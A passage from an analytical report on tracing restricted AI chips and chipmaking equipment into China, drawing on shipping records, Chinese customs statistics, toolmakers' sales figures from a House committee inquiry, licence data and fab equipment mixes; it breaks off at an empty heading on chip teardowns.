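- **A trip for testing.** Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing plants, and then on to Hong Kong. A chip sent for testing would normally go back to its maker or on to its customer. A trading company in Hong Kong is an odd next stop.
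- **A few dominant buyers.** Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New and ELB International, received most of the goods sent there. ELB is the firm in the Etron trail, but the two investigations probably used overlapping trade records, so this is not independent confirmation.

Profit New also traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025. This seems to be part of the $13.4 million. If so, a single day accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and the shipments were less regular than C4ADS suggests when it calls them "a consistent pattern". Tom's Hardware suggests that the company was rushing to beat new controls that April, but the main change that month concerned the H20. The shipments in the study contained A100s, H100s and chips from the family used in the RTX 4090, all of which the rules already covered.

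Tom's Hardware makes two further mistakes. It calls the Southeast Asian route "technically legal", but sending an A100 from Vietnam to China is a reexport and needs a US licence, though the middleman may not have broken Vietnamese law. It also says that Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware went to China, but C4ADS says only that Megaspeed imported it and that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

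C4ADS says its figures are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the documents. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. The 50 shipments in C4ADS's three years of trade data were worth little more than 1% of that.

### Aivres, Inspur and Maginfra

A much larger flow starts in California. In March 2023 the United States put Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, on the Entity List. Soon afterwards the sign outside its Silicon Valley office changed to Aivres, the new name of its American subsidiary, which is not on the list. The New York Times examined thousands of shipping records, company documents and contracts to trace Aivres's business, in an investigation that The Indian Express also published.

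Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips and related Nvidia equipment. The recipients were data-centre and technology firms serving Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The figures come from trade records analysed by the Times and the data firm ImportGenius.

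These records show servers entering Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies could rent them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes one such case, in which Aivres servers went to a company in Jakarta that rented out their chips to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Jakarta company had 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips, consistent with the reported total. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time.

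Announced plans can be much larger than deliveries. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) reported that Aolani, a Southeast Asian cloud firm, would buy about 500 systems from Aivres for ByteDance's use, which could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it was operating about $100 million of hardware at the time. The planned purchase works out to 72 chips and about $5 million per system, so each system is a whole rack. A customs entry for "computer, 1 unit" could mean an eight-chip server or a 72-chip rack, and the price is often the only way to tell.

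The Times also found a second flow, which did enter China. Companies in Inspur's network sent technology to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which shipped expensive servers without detailed descriptions to a new Chinese company called Maginfra. In six months Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia, including more than 1,500 at prices consistent with high-end AI servers.

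If those 1,500 servers accounted for the whole $700 million, they cost about $470,000 each. That is plausible for a server with eight H100s or H200s. It looks low for the newest Blackwell servers, which sold for around $1 million on China's grey market in April, though the price declared to customs may not match the grey-market price. Price alone can't identify the chips, and no published record shows what was inside these servers.

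Maginfra is government-owned and has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but several clues point to a connection. It is registered down the street from Inspur's headquarters in Jinan. The legal representative of its parent company has held posts at firms connected with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners, and many of its patents name inventors who had worked for Inspur. The same kinds of clues tie other companies to Huawei.

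A Times reporter who visited Maginfra's registered address found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. People working on the same floor had not seen anyone use it. Inspur's own registered office was also quiet. Inspur had moved its registration there days after the 2023 listing, and a guard said the company was really based at the industrial park down the street. An empty office is suspicious when a company imports $700 million of goods, but many real companies register at an address where nobody works. Maginfra certainly had customers, including a division of a state-owned bank that signed a $165 million contract with it in November 2025.

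The US government has also approved Maginfra to buy H200s. This does not readily explain the Malaysian servers, because the easier licence review covers only H200s sent from the United States. William George, ImportGenius's research director, sees a state-sponsored network for getting around export controls. The evidence is consistent with his view, but it does not establish a violation because the chip models are unknown. Inspur, Aivres and Maginfra did not answer the newspaper's questions.

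The main flows have quite different legal positions:

| Flow | Position |
|---|---|
| Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia | No published proof of a breach. Buying restricted goods on behalf of Inspur Group would have been illegal, and US officials have looked into the business |
| Chinese firms renting those servers | Widely treated as legal at the time, though BIS disputes this |
| Malaysian servers sent to Maginfra | Unexplained. Illegal if they held restricted chips and had no licence |
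| C4ADS's 50 shipments | Alleged diversion. The records name restricted chips, but no court has tested the evidence |
| Megaspeed's imports | Under investigation. Importing the servers is not evidence that they went on to China |

IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* likewise concludes that the Aivres records do not prove an illegal transfer of chips to China. Shipments on this route may now shrink. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly stopped its manufacturing partners from sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

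A false description could hide a flow like this from a search of the records. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the exporter had allegedly declared as electronic components. The servers were worth $12.1 million, or about $400,000 each. A search for unusually expensive "components" might have found them, even though a search for "server" would have missed them.

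Even an accurate description of a shipment may not show whether it contains restricted chips. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that WireScreen found trade records of a Chinese reseller sending servers and semiconductors to Russia. The same firm had advertised restricted Nvidia servers, but the records did not name the maker of the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips.

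### Chipmaking machines in the customs statistics

Chinese customs publishes monthly totals for chipmaking equipment imports by product, country and place, but it doesn't name the companies behind individual shipments. The totals show that China imported $47.1 billion of this equipment in 2024, 30% of it from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025).

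The country listed in these statistics is a poor guide to who made the machine. *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a Nikkei Asia analysis republished by KrASIA, found that China's direct imports from the United States fell by a third in 2025, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion. But the US toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years.

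American toolmakers' factories in Southeast Asia explain the region's figures better than diversion does. Lam is expanding in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore. Even if every machine from the three countries were American, the total would be only about $11 billion. Part of the remaining gap is service revenue, which customs figures for machines don't include. The companies also ship from other countries. Figures sorted by where a shipment started would count the Applied Materials machines that reached SMIC through South Korea as Korean.

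Where a machine is made can affect whether it can legally be shipped to China. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that Lam could not send a certain advanced etching chamber to China from its American factories, but could legally sell the same chamber to an advanced Chinese fab from its Malaysian factory as long as no Americans were involved. BIS extended its rules on foreign-made equipment that December, which may have changed the legal status of such a shipment.

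Chinese customs sorts imports by three locations, and CEIC republishes all three breakdowns in its *China USD* data series. The customs district is where the goods cleared customs, so a machine for a fab in Wuhan could be counted under Shanghai. The importer's location is where the importing company is registered, which may be a trading firm's office in Beijing. The consumer's location is where the goods are due to be used. It is usually the best of the three for finding a fab, and its figures go down to individual cities.

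Published figures break down lithography imports by the importer's location. For Dutch machines from 2015 to 2022, Li Panpan of the trade service JW Insights put Jiangsu first among the provinces with 24.5%, followed by Shanghai, Beijing, Hubei and Anhui. The total was within about 5% of ASML's reported sales in China, which suggests that little was missing. But Jiangsu has large foreign-owned fabs, including SK Hynix's in Wuxi and TSMC's in Nanjing, so its lead is weak evidence about Chinese companies' purchases.

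Buyers can be easier to identify in a province with fewer fabs. In January and February 2024 China imported 32 Dutch lithography machines for $1.057 billion, according to TrendForce's *China Imports 32 Lithography Systems in 2 Months* (2024). Importers registered in Shandong bought $131 million worth. SiEn, then a large customer of all five big toolmakers, has its fab in Shandong. It is a strong candidate for at least some of these machines, but it is not named in the customs figures and the province has other chipmakers. SiEn was not yet on the Entity List, so such a purchase would not in itself suggest a breach.

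Prices can help identify the type of machine, since neither lithography code separates immersion scanners from simpler ones. The 32 machines averaged $33 million each, compared with about $10 million in May 2023. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 for $5–7 billion, or roughly $67 million each. At that price, about 13 of the 32 machines would be immersion scanners if the others cost $10 million each. Shandong's $131 million would buy two immersion scanners, or one immersion scanner and about six simpler machines. These counts are rough because the simpler machines vary widely in price.

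Monthly figures also vary a lot. Bank of America's tracker of the same customs data showed lithography imports of $1.03 billion in October 2025, up 90% on a year earlier but down 25% on the previous month. That sum would buy about 15 immersion scanners, so a few early or late deliveries can look like a trend. Anyone tracing shipments should add up several months of imports and compare them with a fab's construction dates.

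Even perfect city-level data would not identify the buyer in the biggest chip cities. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) finds that equipment imports are increasingly concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, and each has several fabs. In Shenzhen, Patel and colleagues found a new PST fab next to one of SMIC's, when only SMIC was on the Entity List. The city's customs total would be the same whichever company installed a machine.

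### Parts for older scanners

Chinese fabs making advanced smartphone and AI chips have also upgraded machines they already have, fitting older ASML scanners such as the NXT:1980i with better wafer stages, lenses and sensors from the secondary market, Fudzilla reports. A more precise stage, which carries the wafer under the lens, reduces overlay error, the most important improvement for multipatterning. ASML is allowed to maintain these machines but not to upgrade them beyond narrow limits, and third-party suppliers and engineers have provided the upgrades it can't, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

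Both accounts, like OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*, go back to one Financial Times report based on unnamed people familiar with the upgrades. No known public shipping record connects any of these parts to a particular fab, and such a record would be hard to find. Parts for chipmaking machines have their own customs code, 8486.90, but a dealer might declare a lens as optical equipment or a sensor as a measuring instrument. Fabs also take parts from one machine to repair another, a chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia, and that leaves no customs record.

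A complete scanner is much harder to hide than a server because it arrives in many crates and needs specialists to install it. A server weighs about as much as two people, runs on widely available software and may never need its maker again. According to Asia Times, removing a scanner's wafer stage without factory calibration can ruin an alignment that field engineers cannot easily restore, and the repair requires software keys from the vendor. The American Enterprise Institute says that these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff on site.

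ASML has repeated chances to see where a scanner is, through engineers' visits, software and orders for spare parts. The owner of a diverted scanner would have to do without this support or mislead the people who came to service it. TrendForce relays an unverified report that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML scanner while trying to copy it and had to ask ASML for help.

However, most of this evidence stays inside ASML, and outsiders see it only if the company, a court or a legislature releases it. An engineer who services a scanner also may not know which chips it makes. If the Financial Times's sources are right, some fabs can already replace stages and lenses without ASML's help, which would make a diverted machine easier to keep running.

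The MATCH Act, an American bill, would ban companies from servicing immersion scanners at SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. A think-tank report summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) suggests that China's immersion scanners would deteriorate sharply within a year without ASML's maintenance. But the ban would also end regular visits by ASML's engineers, who are among the few outsiders able to confirm where the machines are.

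## Reading the suppliers' sales records

A toolmaker's sales records name the fab that bought a machine, which customs figures rarely do. These records are normally confidential, and the fullest public account comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which spent 11 months collecting figures from the five largest toolmakers and published its findings in October 2025. Most of the published figures are totals, so they are better evidence of how much restricted companies bought than of which machines went to which fab.

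### What the committee asked for

The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat wrote to the five companies in November 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) lists their questions. They asked each company for:

- its revenue from China in fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024 to date, and how it defined that revenue
- how much came from licensed sales, state-owned buyers and distributors
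- how much came from companies now on certain US lists, and how much from companies already listed when the sale took place
- its 30 largest customers in China
- every US export licence application since January 2021, with the end user
- the number of machines of each model shipped to China each year, with the most advanced node each model could handle

The leaders asked for models and customers, but not for the models each customer bought, so even complete answers would not have shown the committee what equipment was in a particular fab.

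In *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP criticised Lam for missing agreed deadlines. The committee's final report states that all five companies cooperated. The committee sent each company summaries of the findings about that company at several stages, offered to meet, and used the companies' comments "where appropriate". It assumed that the companies' figures were accurate.

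The data cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The companies' fiscal years end at different times, so a machine sold in October 2024 counts towards 2024 at ASML but 2025 at Lam. The committee converted all euro and yen figures at fixed rates of $1.14 to the euro and $0.0071 to the yen. Average rates in 2024 were closer to $1.08 and $0.0066, so its dollar figures for that year are roughly 5% too high for ASML and 7% too high for Tokyo Electron. This does not affect percentages of a single company's revenue.

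### What the $38 billion includes

The five toolmakers' sales to China rose from about $23 billion in 2022, or 25% of their revenue, to $38 billion in 2024, or 39%. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) reports that China accounted for 44% of 2024 revenue at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam, 41% at KLA, and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials.

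Some of this money may have come from foreign companies. The committee describes it as revenue from chip facilities in China, which would include foreign-owned plants such as SK Hynix's. But $26.2 billion came from companies in which the Chinese state ultimately held at least 50.1%, so at most about $12 billion could have come from foreign-owned plants.

Some toolmakers told the committee that in 2023 they shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022 because customers elsewhere had cut their spending. If so, part of the jump in sales came from late deliveries, and the annual totals are a poor guide to when Chinese fabs decided to expand.

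Eight customers appeared in all five toolmakers' top 30 in China for 2022–2024. Five were restricted: SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, PST and SiEn. Appearing on all five lists is good evidence that each of them bought from all five toolmakers, but a place in the top 30 is a poor guide to how much a fab spent.

Differences between the customer lists can also be informative. PXW was a top-30 customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron but of none of the American companies. After the United States added PXW to its Entity List in December 2022, American toolmakers needed a licence to supply it, while ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly did not. This is the pattern one would expect if the listing had cut off most American sales.

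### Restricted now or restricted then

The Select Committee called a company restricted if it was on any of three US lists, or was a known affiliate of a company that was. The lists are BIS's Entity List, a Treasury list that limits American investment, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Of the three, only the Entity List requires a licence for goods, so many sales to "restricted" companies needed no licence.

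A supplier's sales to restricted companies can correctly be totaled with or without the sales made before the buyers were listed. Suppose a toolmaker sells a fab $100 million of machines in 2022, $200 million in 2023 and $300 million in 2024. BIS lists the fab in December 2024, when $20 million of the 2024 machines have yet to ship. The toolmaker has sold $600 million to a company that is restricted now, but only $20 million to a company that was restricted at the time of sale.

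The choice has a large effect on the real figures for 2024:

| Share of worldwide revenue, 2024 | From companies restricted by February 2025 | From companies restricted at the time of sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 20% | 2% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 19% | 9% |

If we count sales to every company restricted by February 2025, the American and foreign toolmakers look equally dependent on restricted buyers. If we count only sales to companies that were already restricted when they bought, ASML and Tokyo Electron were more than four times as dependent as the American toolmakers. Tracing what equipment these fabs own means counting all their purchases, but judging how suppliers responded to the lists means counting only sales made after each listing.

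The committee's most quoted figure of this kind uses the broader count. Companies restricted by February 2025 accounted for 45% of four toolmakers' combined China revenue from 2022 to 2024. The committee left out Applied Materials, whose figures omitted affiliates and used the lists as they stood in November 2024, a month before BIS added SwaySure, PST and SiEn.

ASML sold $2.98 billion to already-restricted companies in 2024, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and the three American toolmakers together $786 million. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022. The total is approximate because Applied's figure includes some sales made before the buyer was listed. One of the committee's endnotes instead has American sales to already-restricted companies growing by 16% and sales under the broader count falling, but its writer probably swapped the two definitions.

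ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies appear to have dipped in early 2025, after the December listings, but stayed above the 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the dip was a lasting change or only reflected delivery dates.

### Did Lam move its sales?

The committee found that Lam "may have shifted" sales from restricted fabs to newer ones that the government had not yet listed. Between fiscal 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to already-restricted companies fell by about $900 million. Its sales to all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion.

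The larger total includes all the companies in the smaller one, so subtracting the smaller from the larger gives the total for companies that the government restricted later. The amounts below are approximate because they are calculated from the committee's percentages.

| Lam's customers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
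| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |

The shift is even larger than the committee's comparison suggests. Lam's sales to companies that were only later restricted rose by almost $3 billion, which accounts for all of its growth in China. This increase is about three times what Lam lost from already-restricted customers, so replacing lost sales can explain only about a third of it.

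A large part of the rest may have come from CXMT, the DRAM maker. The Defense Department put it on its military-company list in January 2025, in time for the committee's February cut-off. CXMT bought from four of the five toolmakers, though the committee does not say which. It was already an established company with its own reasons to expand, so sales to it would be weak evidence that Lam was supplying stand-ins for listed fabs.

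A forecast from early 2025 supports this explanation. The investment bank TD Cowen expected the new trade restrictions to cost Lam $700 million that year, according to Lapedus in *Q4 Equipment Earnings*. If SwaySure, PST and SiEn had accounted for most of the $3.3 billion, losing them as customers should have cost Lam much more. CXMT was not on the Entity List, so Lam could still sell it many machines. But the $700 million is only an analyst's estimate, and the new fabs might have bought less in 2025 even without the restrictions.

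The newer fabs also had reasons to buy that were unrelated to Lam's older customers. The plants at Guanlan were built between 2022 and 2025 and would have needed machines then. A fab that expected to be listed also had a reason to order early from American suppliers, since a listing would disrupt their deliveries most.

Tokyo Electron is a useful comparison because it could mostly keep selling to listed companies, so it had less need to replace them as customers. Even so, the share of its China revenue that came from companies restricted later rose from about 23% to 30%. This suggests those companies were buying more from suppliers in general. But their share of Lam's China revenue rose by 42 percentage points, so general growth in demand is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

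The figures are therefore strong evidence that Lam sold far more to companies the government later restricted, but weak evidence that it redirected sales to them. Lam's order book could settle whether it did. If the new fabs ordered before Lam lost its older customers, they were not replacements for those customers. The committee would be right that Lam redirected sales if it built machines for SMIC or YMTC and then delivered them to SwaySure.

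The committee did not look for illegal activity and did not accuse Lam or anyone else of it. BIS's case against Applied Materials was separate. Each toolmaker told the committee that it had complied fully with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so.

The companies said little in public. In Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025), Mark Dougherty, head of Tokyo Electron's American unit, said the industry's China sales had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules, and welcomed more coordination between the US and Japanese governments. Lam did not respond to questions about its China strategy, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025).

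### What licence applications add

A licence application names the intended user, so it can connect a supplier to a fab even when no sale follows. The Select Committee published counts for two unnamed toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates:

| Outcome | Toolmaker A, January 2021 to December 2024 | Toolmaker B, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
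| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without a decision | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 56% of toolmaker A's applications and 59% of toolmaker B's. The rates rise to 83% and 89% if we count only the applications that BIS approved or denied. Either pair may be useful, as long as the writer states which applications the percentages cover.

When BIS listed SMIC in 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and it judged other equipment case by case. The approvals therefore do not mean that BIS allowed SMIC to equip an advanced line. The data did not identify the approved items, but the committee thought they were very unlikely to be advanced equipment. One application can also cover many SMIC affiliates, so the approval figures are not counts of machines or fabs.

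### Reading the published accounts

Listed toolmakers publish accounts that normally include sales by country. China's share of a company's revenue can fall while its sales there grow, as Lam's latest figures show. In the quarter to 27 September 2026, China accounted for 35% of Lam's revenue, or $2.89 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). A year earlier the share was 43%, but Lam's total revenue was much smaller, so its China sales were only about $2.3 billion.

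China's share of Applied Materials' revenue also fell while the company's sales there rose, according to Reuters' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). The share was 25% in the latest quarter, down from 29% a year before, but sales in China rose by about 35% to $2.64 billion. Demand for AI chips had raised sales in other countries even faster, so a falling China share is not evidence that Chinese fabs are buying less.

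ASML's figure uses a different denominator, equipment sales without service revenue. China accounted for 23% of those sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Counting machines instead of revenue changes China's share even more. In 2024 China bought 59% of the lithography machines that ASML sold but accounted for only 36% of its revenue, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere cost far more.

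Unit figures can also be checked against other evidence. The committee found that 70% of ASML's immersion scanners went to China in 2024. ASML sold 129 of them worldwide that year, so China received about 90. The American Enterprise Institute's estimate is the same, though it may rest on the same data.

A single quarter's figures don't reliably show a trend. China's share of Lam's revenue was 26% in the June 2026 quarter before rising to 35%, and Lam expects it to fall substantially in December. Doug Bettinger, Lam's finance chief, said that domestic Chinese customers would drive the fall and that multinationals with plants in China would remain fairly strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*. Lam's regional sales table does not separate these two groups, so executives' comments to analysts can be more useful than the table.

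Executives also comment on licensing, though seldom in much detail. Lam says licence rules have already reduced its China revenue and may reduce it further. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 equipment revenue to come from China. ASML also expects strong demand there in 2027, partly from new fabs, according to the same article.

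Notes on customer concentration are usually of limited help in identifying buyers. Accounting rules make a listed company disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but not necessarily by name. Applied Materials had revenue of $34.45 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* (2026), so a fab would have to spend more than $3.4 billion with it in a year to appear in these notes. The notes are more useful for small suppliers, because a parts maker with revenue of $200 million has to disclose a customer that spends $20 million.

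### Service records

A sales record shows who bought a machine, but the machine may have moved since. Service records can be better evidence of where it is now. An engineer's report typically gives the machine's serial number, the site, the date, the fault and the parts fitted. A series of reports can show that a machine stayed in one building or moved from one fab to another. Regular orders for parts that wear out suggest that the machine is running, not in storage.

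Toolmakers hold much of this information. Lam's service and related sales were nearly $2.5 billion in the September 2026 quarter, about 30% of its revenue. Zacks reports that more than 37,000 of Applied's process chambers worldwide use its AIx monitoring platform. Neither company breaks these figures down by fab.

The Select Committee obtained some evidence about servicing from licence applications. In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to China, naming SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries there as end users on the same applications. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. The applications are still good evidence that ASML expected to support equipment at both fabs, but they do not identify the machines.

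Machines may still have been serviced when a US licence was refused or delayed, because ASML can supply most parts from the Netherlands without BIS's permission. ASML also has a repair centre in Beijing, so an export record may show a part going to ASML's own subsidiary but not the fab that eventually received it.

American toolmakers are likely to have incomplete records on the fabs of greatest interest, because US persons need a licence to service machines at a Chinese fab making advanced chips, even machines installed years earlier. The committee wants BIS to require toolmakers to inspect Chinese fabs regularly and to fit suitable machines with technology that reports their location.

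## Inferring what kind of chip a fab can make

A sales or service record can show that a machine is in a fab, but it seldom shows what the fab makes with it. Fabs use most of their equipment for many kinds of chip, so analysts look at which types of machine a fab has bought, and in what proportions, to estimate what it could make. They can check the estimate by taking apart finished chips, but only if they know which fab made them. Some of Huawei's AI chips, for example, turned out to have been made by TSMC in Taiwan.

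### Machines that fit many nodes

Nearly all the equipment used to make chips at 10 nm and below can also make chips at 14 nm and older nodes, and vice versa, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 study by the think tank CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that fabs sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment between these nodes. SMIC was selling 14 nm chips in 2019, so it already owned nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm.

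This reuse weakened the "uniquely required" test in SMIC's Entity Listing. Toolmakers could truthfully say in their applications that a machine was also used to make older kinds of chips, and BIS often approved the sale.

A few machines have only advanced uses, and EUV scanners are the clearest example. Advanced NAND memory needs cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only Lam and Tokyo Electron make them. Lam also makes an etching chamber that is essential for the transistors in the newest 2 nm chips, and in 2024 it could ship that chamber to China from Malaysia. Finding one of these machines in a fab is strong evidence of advanced work, though a single machine may be used only for research.

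A fab may also be able to use a tool for more advanced chips than the toolmaker advertises. SMIC has tested a lithography machine designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm chips, and possibly on 5 nm chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

### What each type of machine suggests

Knowing that a fab has an immersion scanner does little to narrow down which chips it can make. Chipmakers adopted these machines at around the 45 nm node, and the same model can serve logic processes from there down to 7 nm. A 28 nm fab might order ASML's original NXT:1980i, but Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, point out that TSMC used the same machine to bring its own 7 nm process into mass production.

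The number of scanners is more useful if the tracer also knows how many wafers the fab processes, because a finer process needs more exposures per wafer. In their 2023 article, Patel and colleagues count over 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip. The figures may differ because a layer that needs three exposures counts as one layer but three steps.

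Etching and deposition machines can be evidence of multipatterning because one common method replaces extra exposures with extra films. It works like this:

1. The scanner prints ridges 20 nm wide, one every 80 nm.
2. A deposition machine coats them with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. An etcher removes the film from all flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the ridges.
4. Another etching step removes the ridges themselves.

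The fab now has a line every 40 nm from a single exposure. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on those lines, with a thinner film, gives a line every 20 nm. The film has to be extremely even, so fabs often use atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds it up about one layer of atoms at a time. A large order for ALD machines and precise etchers may point to multipatterning even if the fab has few scanners. But memory makers also use multipatterning, and 28 nm logic fabs use ALD to insulate their transistors, so the tracer has to check whether the order is larger than those uses would explain.

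Large orders for overlay-measuring machines can also be a sign of multipatterning. Orders for other inspection machines can suggest how far along a process is. Electron-beam machines can find defects too small for optical inspection, but they are slow, so fabs rely on them most while developing a process. A fab with many of them for its size may be developing a new process, or it may be making automotive chips, whose buyers demand very low failure rates even at old nodes.

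High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in an AI chip's package, needs a different set of tools. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips with copper wires running vertically through them. To make it, a manufacturer etches deep holes into each DRAM wafer, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary support, grinds it thin and stacks the separate chips, often joining them with heat and pressure. A DRAM maker that buys deep silicon etchers, copper-plating machines, temporary bonders, wafer grinders and stacking machines is probably preparing to make HBM.

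Each of those machines alone is weak evidence. Makers of camera and motion sensors also use deep silicon etchers, and packaging companies use bonders for many products. HBM work may also be split between a DRAM fab and a packaging plant, so a search of the fab's purchases could miss the equipment bought by the packaging plant.

### Two fabs with the same scanners

Suppose a tracer has complete equipment lists for two logic fabs. The figures are invented.

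| Machine | Fab A | Fab B |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 8 | 8 |
| Simpler "dry" scanners | 32 | 5 |
| Ion implanters | 40 | 10 |
| ALD machines | 10 | 30 |
| Overlay-measuring machines | 10 | 12 |

Immersion scanners alone do not distinguish a 28 nm fab from a 7 nm fab. Patel and colleagues used a cautious figure of 165 wafers an hour for each scanner. At that rate, a scanner that runs five hours out of six makes about 100,000 exposures a month, so eight scanners make about 800,000. That is enough for 100,000 wafers at 28 nm, if each needs 8 immersion exposures, or 20,000 wafers at 7 nm, if each needs 40.

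The number of dry scanners helps show which kind of chip a fab is equipped to make. Suppose a 28 nm wafer also needs 32 dry exposures and a 7 nm wafer needs 25, and that dry scanners work at the same speed as immersion scanners. Fab A's 32 dry scanners can then process 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, the same number as its immersion scanners. If Fab B made 28 nm chips, its five dry scanners would limit it to about 15,600 wafers a month, and it would need only two of its eight immersion scanners. At 7 nm, it would use all 13 scanners at full capacity.

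The rest of the list supports this reading. Fab B has three times as many ALD machines as Fab A and slightly more machines for measuring overlay, but only a quarter as many implanters. It appears to process far fewer wafers but do much more to each one.

Nikon and Canon in Japan also make dry scanners, so a tracer whose equipment list comes only from Dutch records might miss most of Fab A's dry scanners and mistake it for an advanced fab. Even a complete list could not distinguish a 7 nm process from a 10 nm one, or show that either works.

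### Other reasons to buy

Fab B may also have bought scanners before it needed them. According to CSIS, SMIC has built up a large number of machines and perhaps a stock of spare parts. CSIS's sources said toolmakers call Chinese orders "non-market demand" because the customers buy for strategic reasons. Service records are a good way to check whether Fab B bought early.

The fab may really be building a mature line. In 2023 Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC was buying machines ostensibly for 28 nm and using them for 7 nm, but CSIS notes that SMIC also has a large and growing group of 28 nm customers. A mature line can also become an advanced one later. In 2021 a Chinese news outlet reported that Huahong Factory No. 6, a plant in Shanghai, would start at 28 nm and eventually move to 14 nm. CSIS describes the plant as SMIC's, though its name suggests it belongs to Hua Hong.

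A company's past products may reveal little about its plans. Hua Hong, for example, is known for simpler chips but is reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's AI-chip work for Huawei, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department has told at least one American manufacturer to stop supplying a Hua Hong facility. No known teardown has yet identified a 7 nm chip from the group, so the evidence for its advanced process still consists of reports about its plans and equipment.

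A research line usually has one or two machines of each type and few repeat orders. But research and production can share a building. CSIS reports that SMIC both develops new processes and makes 7 nm chips in volume at its SN2 fab in Shanghai. A fab may also have a foreign machine for comparison with a domestic one. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Chinese fabs often place the two side by side and run the same experiments on both.

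A fab that buys a second-hand machine of a model it already runs may be using it for spare parts. An order for a single module, such as a wafer stage, is more likely to be for a repair or an upgrade than for new capacity.

Transfer to another fab is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the original purchase looks normal. CSIS's sources disagreed about how common such transfers were. One described illegal diversion of materials and spare parts as "rampant". Others said that rumours of complete machines being diverted were entirely false, and that third parties, not American firms, had diverted the parts. CSIS had no proof for either account. Both could be true if parts were easy to divert and complete machines were not.

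### Taking a chip apart

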